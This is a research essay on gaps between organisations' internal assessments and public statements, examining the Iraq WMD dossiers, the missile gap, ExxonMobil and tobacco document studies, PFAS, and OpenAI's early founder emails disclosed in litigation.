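Officials began drafting the white paper in May 2002 at the request of the National Security Council, months before anyone ordered the secret estimate, and later merged the two. John Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, identified a draft from July 2002, which he took as support for the charge that the government had politicised intelligence. The early drafting also means that some of the caveats missing from the white paper may never have been in its drafts, rather than having been deleted. The public still got a more confident account than the agencies held in October, but that difference alone cannot show that anyone set out to mislead.

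The same count would work on an AI developer's risk report and its chief executive's speech. The critic would match each public claim to its internal counterpart and record whether the speech kept the caveats, conditions and named dissents. The sample has to include reassuring claims as well as alarming ones, because a speechwriter who shortens everything will remove caveats from both. The count will still miss threats that the speech never mentions.

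### Speeches that went further

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence returned to the subject in June 2008. Its report, *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated*, compared five major speeches by President George W. Bush, Vice President Dick Cheney and Secretary of State Colin Powell, and some other statements, with the intelligence available when they spoke.

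Rockefeller (2008), by then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* that the committee had found that many of the officials' statements accurately reflected the intelligence, even though the intelligence itself was flawed. But officials had often left out dissents and spoken with more certainty than the agencies had.

Adding caveats would not have made some public statements match the intelligence. The committee found that the intelligence did not support suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaida were partners. It also found that the intelligence contradicted claims that Saddam was prepared to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction for attacks on the United States. In the secret estimate, the agencies had suggested only that he might help al-Qaida as a last resort, and they had low confidence even in that.

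The committee adopted its 2008 reports by ten votes to five and did not say why officials had made the unsupported statements. An aide said in the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* that it was "inherently problematic to try to climb inside the heads" of policymakers. Comparing documents shows what officials could have known, but not what they had read and believed, which requires other evidence.

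### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on Iraq on 24 September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, took responsibility for the text. The committee had never produced a public document before.

In a 9 September assessment, the JIC admitted that it knew "little about Iraq's CBW [chemical and biological weapons] work since late 1998". Salon (2004) reported that the dossier replaced this admission with a much softer statement that intelligence rarely gives a complete account but in this case added significantly to what was already public. Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". PBS (2004) reported that a later review criticised this description for reinforcing the impression of firm evidence.

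Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led that review. In his statement, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004), he called the failure to make the JIC's warnings clear a "serious weakness". He also criticised the claim that Iraq could deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes. This error differed from a lost caveat because the claim was already unclear in the secret assessment. Butler thought the JIC should not have included it in that form in either document.

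Butler also noticed that the September assessment was intended for military planners. The Iraq Inquiry quotes his finding that its "precautionary judgements" suited that purpose, but that the dossier presented them in shortened form and without the caveats. A commander sending soldiers into Iraq should assume that they might face nerve gas, even if the evidence is thin. Readers of a public dossier will take that assumption for a finding that Iraq has nerve gas. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out, and then told legislators that it had shown the model to be dangerous.

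Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, compared the JIC's judgements with Blair's foreword to the dossier. Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. The dossier's summary attributed a narrower judgement to the JIC, that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological *agents*, the toxic or infectious substances that a weapon delivers. The inquiry found that the intelligence had not established beyond doubt either that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons or that it was still trying to develop nuclear ones.

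A conditional estimate can also mislead readers when they don't know how likely the condition is to be met. The dossier included a claim that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon in one to two years if it obtained fissile material and other essential components abroad. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* criticised the dossier for not addressing how feasible this was.

### What officials believed

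Officials in both countries said they had sincerely believed Iraq was a threat, and there is good evidence that the British officials did. Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC, told the Iraq Inquiry that intelligence was often patchy but that the committee had nevertheless reached a "firm judgment". The Iraq Inquiry also records Sir Richard Dearlove, who headed the Secret Intelligence Service, saying that with hindsight he was still content with the dossier as an account of what they had believed at the time. Blair said in 2016 that he had acted "in good faith", according to The Irish Times' *Chilcot report*.

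The British inquiries did not find that anybody had lied. Butler found no deliberate distortion or culpable negligence in the JIC's assessments. The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier, and it did not question Blair's belief. However, according to the British Academy, Lord Hutton, who had investigated the death of a government weapons expert, thought that suggestions from Blair's press staff might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett.

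The officials were not lying if they sincerely believed their public claims, but those claims still differed from the secret assessments. Blair could be sincerely certain that Iraq had these weapons and still misdescribe the evidence, because "established beyond doubt" describes the strength of the intelligence. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the foreword's wording reflected a distinction between Blair's beliefs and the JIC's judgements. Under the definitions used for AI developers, the foreword may have matched the leader's view while overstating the official assessment.

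Some doubts also failed to reach the most senior officials. Brian Jones, who ran the Defence Intelligence Staff's section on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, recorded reservations about the dossier on 19 September, and his chemical weapons expert did so the next day. Jones's superiors overruled them, relying on an intelligence report neither man had seen. Butler later found the concerns justified. The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that other members of the JIC had known about either man's written reservations.

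### When the secret assessment is wrong

The forces that invaded Iraq found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The aluminum tubes were almost certainly for rockets, as INR had argued and Butler accepted. The secret estimate was therefore wrong about the central question, and the white paper exaggerated the estimate's mistaken conclusion.

The Senate committee found in 2004 that the secret estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The secret estimate thus exaggerated the raw reports, and the white paper then exaggerated the secret estimate. Comparing the white paper with the secret estimate reveals only the second exaggeration.

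Similarly, in Britain, the Iraq Inquiry found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons or programmes. When inspectors found little, the JIC put this down to Iraqi concealment. In September 2004 the Secret Intelligence Service withdrew a significant proportion of the intelligence behind the dossier.

If the CIA had published the whole secret estimate in October 2002, the public would have learned about the tubes and the thin evidence, and those details might have changed some votes. But the public would also have read that the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. The public account would have matched the secret one, but its central claim would still have been false.

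### The missile gap

In the American debate over the "missile gap", from 1957 to 1961, many of the people making the strongest public claims did not have the best evidence, whereas their counterparts in the Iraq case had access to the secret assessments. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the satellite Sputnik that October, and Americans began to fear that they were falling behind. US intelligence agencies had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build.

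| Date of secret estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

The analysts' 1958 figure of 500 launchers described what Soviet industry could build rather than what Soviet leaders would choose to build. Later evidence put the number of operational launchers in 1961 at about four, so the figure was more than a hundred times too high if read as a forecast.

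Senator John F. Kennedy warned the Senate in August 1958 that the United States was likely to fall dangerously behind the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and he made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. His warning resembled the secret estimate of that month, but he left out the estimate's main condition and treated a possible Soviet lead as a likely one. This was the same kind of error as the loss of caveats in the Iraq documents.

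President Dwight Eisenhower had seen evidence that Kennedy had not seen. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since July 1956 without finding the large missile deployments the critics feared. The photographs could not rule out such deployments, because the planes had covered only part of the country, and Air Force analysts argued that the missiles were elsewhere. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 that was due to fly over Plesetsk, the site of the four launchers.

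Eisenhower could not defend himself by publishing the photographs. Revealing the flights, which violated Soviet airspace, would have caused a diplomatic crisis and probably ended them. The photographs remained secret even after the Soviets exposed the programme. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he told Congress that the missile gap "shows every sign" of being a fiction, but he could not show the public his evidence.

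In January 1960, President Eisenhower's Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the latest estimate described what the Soviet Union would probably build, and no longer what it could build. Senator Stuart Symington accused the administration of hiding the threat by adjusting the intelligence to balance the budget. An AI developer that lowered its estimate of a danger because of tests it could not publish would face the same suspicion, and outsiders could not easily tell whether to believe the developer.

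It is less clear whether Kennedy's public claims about the missile gap ever differed from his private assessment. CIA director Allen Dulles briefed him during the 1960 campaign, but historians disagree about how clearly Dulles addressed the gap. In February 1961, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In September, photographs from the new Corona satellites led to the much lower estimate of Soviet launchers, and on 21 October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American nuclear superiority. If Kennedy's administration misled the public, it most likely did so between February and October, although the June estimate of 50 to 100 launchers gave him some reason to wait before denying the gap.

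## How company research compared with what companies told the public

The Iraq comparison involved one secret estimate and one white paper. A company that has studied the harm its product does may leave decades of memos, papers, speeches and advertisements, and a critic who looks hard enough will find an alarming memo to contrast with a soothing advertisement. Researchers can reduce this problem with document coding, which means labeling every document in a collection by the same rules and comparing the totals. Any single quotation then has little effect on the result.

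The best-known example concerns ExxonMobil, the oil company formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999. In 2015, journalists published memos showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning executives about global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil replied that its critics had cherry-picked statements and challenged the public to read the documents and decide. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

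### Coding the ExxonMobil documents

Supran and Oreskes first chose 187 documents. They took internal memos that the journalists and ExxonMobil had put online, and scientific papers that ExxonMobil had listed in its defence. They added "advertorials", paid advertisements written like opinion pieces, which Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran in the New York Times.

They then sorted the documents by audience. Memos were for colleagues, peer-reviewed papers for scientists, and advertorials for the public. A fourth group contained technical reports, speeches, and company pamphlets.

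Next they classified each document by whether its writers accepted that global warming was real and caused by humans. They marked the relevant passages and gave each document one label, such as "acknowledge", "doubt" or "acknowledge and doubt". Implicit acceptance also counted as acknowledgement. For example, they counted a 1995 paper about making the oceans absorb more carbon dioxide, because such research assumes that emissions cause warming.

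Supran and Oreskes applied a special rule to older documents, since doubting human-caused warming in 1980 was good scientific practice. They classed doubt that warming was real as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt that humans caused it as reasonable up to 1995. They chose those years because they dated the first conclusions on each point by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, to 1990 and 1995.

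One of the two researchers coded every document. To check that the rules were clear, both independently coded 36 of the documents, and they gave the same overall label 89% of the time. Because some of that agreement would happen by chance, they also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Theirs was 0.85, which implies that two people guessing would have disagreed about 73% of the time, compared with the actual 11%.

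The last step was to compare the shares, counting only documents with a position on the question:

| Document type | Total | With a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Expressed only unreasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 1 (2%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | At most 1 (5%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 6 (17%) |
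| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 21 (81%) |

The remaining documents either combined acceptance with doubt or expressed only reasonable doubt.

### What the percentages leave out

The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the rule about reasonable doubt. Without it, Supran and Oreskes counted only 3 of 18 internal documents (17%) as plain acceptance, while 11 were mixed and 4 expressed doubt. The contrast with the advertisements remains, because 14 of the 18 internal documents included at least some acceptance of human-caused warming, compared with 5 of 26 advertisements.

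The views of Exxon's staff are probably better described as mixed. In a 1982 briefing, they estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. They also wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, and that nobody was likely to detect it before 1995. These statements are compatible, and together they reasonably summarize the science at the time.

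The Iraq white paper kept the alarming claims and dropped the caveats, while the oil companies' advertisements did the opposite. In 1997, Mobil told newspaper readers that nobody yet knew "what role man-made greenhouse gases might play" in warming. Two years earlier, it had helped an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, write a primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. These two documents allow a better comparison than most in the collection because they come from the same company and nearly the same time.

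The dates of the documents weaken the whole study. Showing a gap requires internal and public accounts from the same period, but the advertisements ran from 1989 to 2004, while all but two of the internal documents predate the IPCC's 1990 report. The 72 peer-reviewed papers do overlap with the advertisements, but they were public, so they show what the company's scientists told other scientists, which isn't necessarily what its executives believed. One scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-wrote 52 of the papers.

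Some of the contradictions between papers and advertisements are also weaker than they look. In 2004, ExxonMobil advertised that scientific uncertainty limited anyone's ability to measure the human role in recent warming, while its scientists were publishing on how to dispose of carbon dioxide. A scientist can study disposal without claiming to know how much of the recent warming humans caused. There is a stronger contradiction between the advertisement and the summary of the IPCC's 2001 report, which Kheshgi, an ExxonMobil scientist, had co-written. The report attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activity.

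Supran and Oreskes also coded whether each document presented warming as serious and as solvable. Of the 21 advertisements that took a position on seriousness, 13 expressed only doubt, while 14 of the 17 internal documents that took a position acknowledged serious harm at least in part. But overall variation this large between the four types of document would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the result is suggestive at best.

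Doubts about whether warming could be stopped at an acceptable cost appeared in 64% of the advertisements but only 9% of the internal documents. Advertisers called the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut emissions, "economy-wrecking". This may have exaggerated the threat from regulation. But Exxon's staff had warned in 1982 that acting early could severely damage the world's economies, so the company may have believed the claim.

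The advertisements also never mentioned the possibility that limits on emissions would leave coal, oil or gas reserves unusable, which threatened the company's own business. Twenty-four of the other documents discussed this possibility, and Exxon staff had raised it as early as 1979.

Supran and Oreskes agree that ExxonMobil did not hide its research, but they object that it "contributed quietly to the science and loudly to raising doubts about it". Other researchers had cited its typical peer-reviewed paper 21 times, while one of its advertisements could reach millions of readers.

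Percentages can't show why the accounts differed. To explain the difference, Supran and Oreskes relied on communications plans from 1988 and 1989, in which Exxon staff proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. These plans are much better evidence of intent than any share of documents, and finding them did not require coding 187 documents.

### Testing Exxon's own forecasts

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts with later temperatures to test how much it had known, since a company accused of hiding what it knew can reply that it knew very little. The study found 16 projections in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with outside researchers. For the other four,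 they reported other people's models.

The first test compared projected and observed warming per decade, from each document's publication to 2019 or to the projection's last year, whichever came first. A projection passed if the difference between the projected and observed rates was within the margin of error. A good climate model can fail this test if its users guessed wrongly about how much coal and oil the world would burn.

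The second test corrects for that by dividing the warming by the change in radiative forcing, which is the extra heating that greenhouse gases cause. If carbon dioxide rises from a concentration C₀ to C₁, the change in forcing is about 5.35 × ln(C₁/C₀) watts per square metre. A doubling of carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so multiplying the ratio of warming to forcing by 3.7 gives the warming implied by a doubling.

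Suppose a forecaster expected carbon dioxide to rise from 340 to 440 parts per million and predicted 1°C of warming. Carbon dioxide reached only 410, and the world warmed by 0.75°C, so the warming forecast was a third too high. But the forecast implied 2.7°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, and the observations implied 2.8°C, so the forecaster understood the climate well and was wrong mainly about emissions.

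Supran and colleagues found that between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched independent projections from the same era. On a skill score where a forecast of no temperature change gets zero, the company's models averaged between 67% and 75%, similar to the independent models.

This makes it hard for ExxonMobil to plead ignorance. In 2000, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". The company's own scientists had been reporting predictions since 1977, and by 2000 these could be checked against two decades of temperatures.

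But the accuracy of a forecast doesn't show how much anyone trusted it when it was made. An executive reading the 1982 projection could not have known that it would prove accurate. Exxon also had no secret knowledge, since university and government scientists were publishing much the same numbers. But people who read its statements in newspapers didn't learn that the company's own scientists agreed with those outside it.

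### ExxonMobil's objections

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, published a rebuttal of the 2017 study in 2020. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he complained that the researchers had examined only a tiny percentage of Mobil's advertisements and that the environmental group Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" them. Inside Climate News is a party to the dispute because it published many of the original memos.

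Swarup's figure was less than 3%. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that at most 4% of the companies' advertisements in the New York Times took any position on human-caused warming. Most were about other subjects, so a small sample was unavoidable. Their reply does not rule out that Greenpeace picked the worst of the relevant advertisements.

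In an addendum, Supran and Oreskes examined a larger set of 1,448 advertisements from newspaper archives. For 1989 to 2004, the share expressing doubt was 72%, compared with 81% in the Greenpeace collection, and the share accepting human-caused warming was 21%, compared with 12%. The larger set mostly confirms the pattern, although the Greenpeace collection somewhat exaggerated it.

Selection is a more serious problem for the internal documents. Nobody outside ExxonMobil knows what else is in its files, and 32 documents are a tiny part of what the company would have written over more than a decade. The 80% figure therefore applies only to the documents that have surfaced. But ExxonMobil could weaken the finding by publishing documents that contradict it, and the documents it selected itself were largely the same as those the journalists selected.

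Swarup also complained that the study mixed up Exxon and Mobil. Only 11 of the original 36 advertisements appeared after the two merged, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, while the memos came overwhelmingly from Exxon. The study's main comparison was therefore largely between Exxon's private views and Mobil's public ones, and both companies could have been honest if Exxon believed in warming and Mobil did not.

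The researchers replied in part that ExxonMobil inherited legal and moral responsibility for both companies, but this doesn't show what Mobil believed in 1997. Counting the later advertisements separately is a better answer. Of the 16 ExxonMobil advertisements between 2000 and 2004 that took a position, 12 (75%) expressed doubt. Exxon had also published doubts before the merger, including a 1996 reference to the "unproven theory" that fossil fuels affect the climate.

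The case against Mobil alone is weaker, but it rests on more than Mobil's associations. In a 1983 status report, Mobil staff described estimates that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 3 to 6°F and perhaps flood coastal cities, though they also noted considerable scientific uncertainty. Mobil later paid for climate research at Columbia University, partly so that its scientists could get to know leading experts. Together with the 1995 primer, this evidence shows that Mobil knew the mainstream view and had endorsed it at least once before its 1997 advertisements.

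ExxonMobil also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor, to review the study. Her paper disclosed the payment, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*, but Swarup said only that she had written it at the company's request. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* quotes her objection that the coders were "as non-blind as could be imagined". The researchers had coded the documents themselves, and Oreskes had already tweeted in 2015 that of course Exxon had misled the public.

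Before Neuendorf's review appeared, Supran and Oreskes had argued in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) that objectivity means using objective methods and being willing to change one's mind, and doesn't require having no opinions. That is true, but blind coding exists because people with opinions can misjudge borderline cases without noticing. Supran and Oreskes's high rate of agreement does not answer this objection, since two people with the same bias will agree with each other. But the objection matters less in practice because they published the quotations behind every label and, by their account, Swarup disputed none of their findings about the 187 documents.

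Comparing documents by computer reduces researcher bias, because word counts don't depend on what the researcher thinks of Exxon. Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, compared 180 documents this way and found that the company had overemphasised some terms and topics in public and avoided others. But vocabulary is a rough guide to belief, and the researchers still had to interpret the results.

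Neuendorf was also right that coding advertisements can't show what readers came to believe. Proving that ExxonMobil misled people would require evidence about its audience, but the documents are enough to show that the advertisements differed from what the company's scientists thought.

### The tobacco companies

The tobacco companies' files are far larger than Exxon's published collection, and a court has ruled on them. In December 1953, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York to discuss new research linking smoking to lung cancer. On 4 January 1954, they ran an advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They claimed there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised to pay for research through a new industry committee.

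Eleven months before the advertisement, Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies and concluded that the clinical evidence tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. By itself, his survey shows only that the company had this conclusion on file, since its executives might have disagreed.

Later documents make an innocent explanation less plausible. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and reported that, with one exception, the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963, Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. As late as April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that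 they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Yeaman's memo was 31 years old by then, so it can't prove what any of those seven men believed. Lawyers obtained the more recent documents and testimony they needed.

The first large batch of internal tobacco company documents was leaked. Merrell Williams, a paralegal working on Brown & Williamson's files, secretly copied thousands of pages, and in 1994 someone anonymously sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Minnesota's lawsuit against the industry later forced the companies to hand over more than 30 million pages, and settlements in 1998 required them to put the documents online.

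The United States government sued the tobacco companies under a racketeering law in 1999. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes. They had denied that smoking was harmful from at least 1953 until at least 2000, though their own documents showed they knew it was. She also found that they had destroyed documents and misused lawyer–client confidentiality to keep research secret.

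Supran and Oreskes could compare groups of documents without showing that any particular executive had read a particular memo. But to find fraud, Judge Kessler had to conclude that the companies knew their statements were false or misleading and intended to deceive. The companies could cross-examine witnesses and call their own, so her conclusions are better tested than a journal article's.

The companies appealed, arguing in part that a judge can't infer a corporation's intent by combining what different employees knew. In 2009, the appeals court upheld most of the ruling. It was sceptical of such a "collective intent", but didn't need to rely on it because there was enough evidence about individual executives. Showing only that one person in a company knew the truth and another denied it in public may therefore establish that the company's public account differed from its internal knowledge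 without proving fraud.

### PFAS

A similar pattern appears in the chemical industry. PFAS are a large family of long-lasting chemicals, made since the 1940s and used in many products. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared formerly secret industry documents with published health research. It found that two manufacturers, DuPont and 3M, had early evidence of harm in the 1960s and broadly understood the dangers by 1970, according to TIME (2023). The public did not learn of the dangers until the late 1990s. The paper also concluded that the industry had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before anyone reported such effects publicly, according to UCSF's *Makers of PFAS Chemicals Covered up the Dangers*.

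Their comparison mainly shows that the chemical companies kept silent about their toxicity studies. Exxon's scientists had published their work, so a determined reader could find it in a library, but outsiders could not look up studies the chemical companies had never published. Reading the companies' public statements more closely would not have revealed what those studies found.

### How far these cases generalise

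All three cases show that a company can hold one view of a danger and present another for many years. Forty years passed between the Frank Statement and the Brown & Williamson leak. The first oil advertisement in the 2017 study appeared 26 years before journalists published Exxon's memos. During those years, governments regulated the companies, scientists studied their products and reporters wrote about them, but the internal documents mostly stayed inside the companies.

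But we can't infer from these cases how common such gaps are, because people learned of the cases through lawsuits and leaks. Lawyers are more likely to demand a company's files when they suspect it hid something, and employees have little reason to leak a memo that matches the company's public statements.

Suppose that 100 companies study the dangers of their products and 10 of them mislead the public. Lawsuits and leaks expose the files of half of those 10, but of only 2% of the honest 90. Outsiders would see about seven sets of files, five of which would show a gap between the company's research and its public statements. Someone who knew only the exposed cases would conclude that nearly three-quarters of companies mislead the public, when the true figure is a tenth.

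The true figure could also be higher than the known cases suggest. Companies that destroy documents or never write anything down are hard to catch, and so are companies whose products cause harm too slowly, or harm too hard to trace, for anyone to sue. A better estimate would need a sample chosen for an unrelated reason, such as all the companies in an industry that went bankrupt and had their records made public as a result.

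In nearly all the known cases, companies also understated a risk. Exxon's warnings about the cost of climate policy are a possible exception. This is partly because lawsuits brought companies' internal files to light. A smoker with lung cancer has a reason to sue a company that called cigarettes safe, but hardly anyone has a reason to sue a company for making its product sound more dangerous than it is. If a tobacco company had privately thought cigarettes were harmless while warning the public about them, its files might never have come out.

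Critics accuse AI developers both of hiding dangers to avoid regulation and of exaggerating them to make their products sound powerful or to burden smaller rivals. The tobacco and oil cases make the first accusation more plausible, since they show that large companies have hidden dangers before, but they provide almost no evidence about the second. Anyone classifying AI developers' risk statements should therefore use labels that can record both, and anyone reading the OpenAI correspondence disclosed in litigation should look for private reassurance as well as alarm.

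## What OpenAI's early private correspondence shows

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's early private reasoning than about any other AI developer's, because a legal dispute between its founders made much of their correspondence public. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-chaired OpenAI when it launched as a non-profit in December 2015. Musk left the board in February 2018, and in February 2024 he sued, claiming that the company had abandoned the mission he had funded. His lawyers obtained emails, text messages and a journal, and OpenAI published more emails in its defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the emails from both sides in date order. The main writers are Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's first chief technology officer and is now its president, and Ilya Sutskever, its first research director.

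Several of OpenAI's emails were written within weeks or days of a public statement on the same subject, whereas most of Exxon's published memos were written years before its advertisements. A change of mind is therefore less likely to explain any difference between OpenAI's private and public statements.

### Google and DeepMind

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory run by Demis Hassabis.

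OpenAI (2015) named no rival in its public announcement on 11 December. It warned that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", and said the world would need a leading research institution willing to put everyone's interests before its own. Readers could guess that the founders didn't trust the existing leaders to do this, but OpenAI did not say so.

In drafts from 8 December, Musk opposed letting the power of AI become "overly concentrated", and Altman opposed leaving it "in the hands of the few". In the version published three days later, OpenAI wrote only that AI should be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". The emails don't show who removed the reference to concentration, or why. But Brockman had told Musk in November that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group", with a message that would appeal to the researchers it hoped to hire,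 some of whom worked for Google.

The fear of Google persisted. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told him they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can outperform people at most valuable work. In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

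The founders planned largely around Google, but they also shared the fear they expressed in public, that AI itself might be dangerous, so this is a mild case of substitution. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" in June 2015, and Brockman wrote in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

Musk was also willing to state the general worry publicly. In April 2016, he drafted a comment for a New York Times journalist saying the founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. The public therefore mainly lacked the name of the company that worried him. The name would have mattered to a Google researcher considering a job offer, or to an official wondering whether Google had too much power, but much less to someone who only wanted to know whether AI was dangerous.

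The founders never agreed on how likely DeepMind was to succeed. Musk wrote in February 2016 that the chance would probably pass 10% within two or three years, but he added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". His figure was partly a planning assumption, set deliberately high. Sutskever replied that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas.

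By September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever also feared Musk himself. He wanted initial control of a proposed for-profit company, and they wrote to him that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The public didn't know about this at the time. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman testified in May 2026 that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI.

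### The promise to share

The emails about openness are easiest to follow beside the public statements:

| Date | Writer and audience | Position on openness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2015 | Altman to Musk | The founders will keep discussing what to open-source and what to withhold |
| 20 November 2015 | Altman to Musk | The board must approve the release of any technology that could endanger humanity |
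| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI to the public | Researchers will be "strongly encouraged to publish", and OpenAI will share any patents |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever to the other founders | OpenAI should become less open as AI gets nearer |
| 21 March 2016 | Brockman's draft answer to Wired magazine | OpenAI gives away its research for now, but might later hold back dangerous technology |
| 31 January 2018 | Brockman to Musk | "We don't encourage paper writing" |
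| 2 April 2018 | Draft of OpenAI's public Charter | OpenAI publishes most of its research, but expects to publish less for safety and security reasons |

OpenAI's website now states the December 2015 goal as making AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without the word "safely". The word was in the original press release, which *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the day it came out. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. A critic who relied on the current page would wrongly think that the founders had left out this condition.

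Some press reports overstated OpenAI's promise. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available, but the announcement only encouraged researchers to publish.

Sutskever's email of 2 January was a response to a critic who thought open-source AI was dangerous and had seen the founders praising it in interviews. The critic pointed to an essay about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. If a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough computers build the unsafe one first.

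Sutskever largely accepted this, writing that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

The public had therefore heard about the benefits of openness while the founders privately expected it to become dangerous. The announcement understated that risk, but only slightly, because it included the word "safely". The understatement may also have been short-lived. Eleven weeks later, Wired's fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, and Brockman planned to answer that this might not be the best approach in the long term.

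Brockman's draft, however, left out recruitment and explained the sharing only as the best thing for the world. The difference matters because a company that shares for the public good should stop when publishing becomes dangerous, while one that shares to attract staff may stop as soon as it can attract them in other ways. But the evidence for the recruitment motive is one parenthetical remark by Sutskever, and Musk's one-word reply could have endorsed any part of the email.

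Brockman made his remark about paper writing in reply to an email about a chart in which Google dominated a major conference, so he had an obvious reason to say that papers were not the goal. The remark looks like a direct contradiction of the 2015 promise but isn't necessarily one, because the promise also covered blog posts and code. OpenAI could discourage papers and still publish its work.

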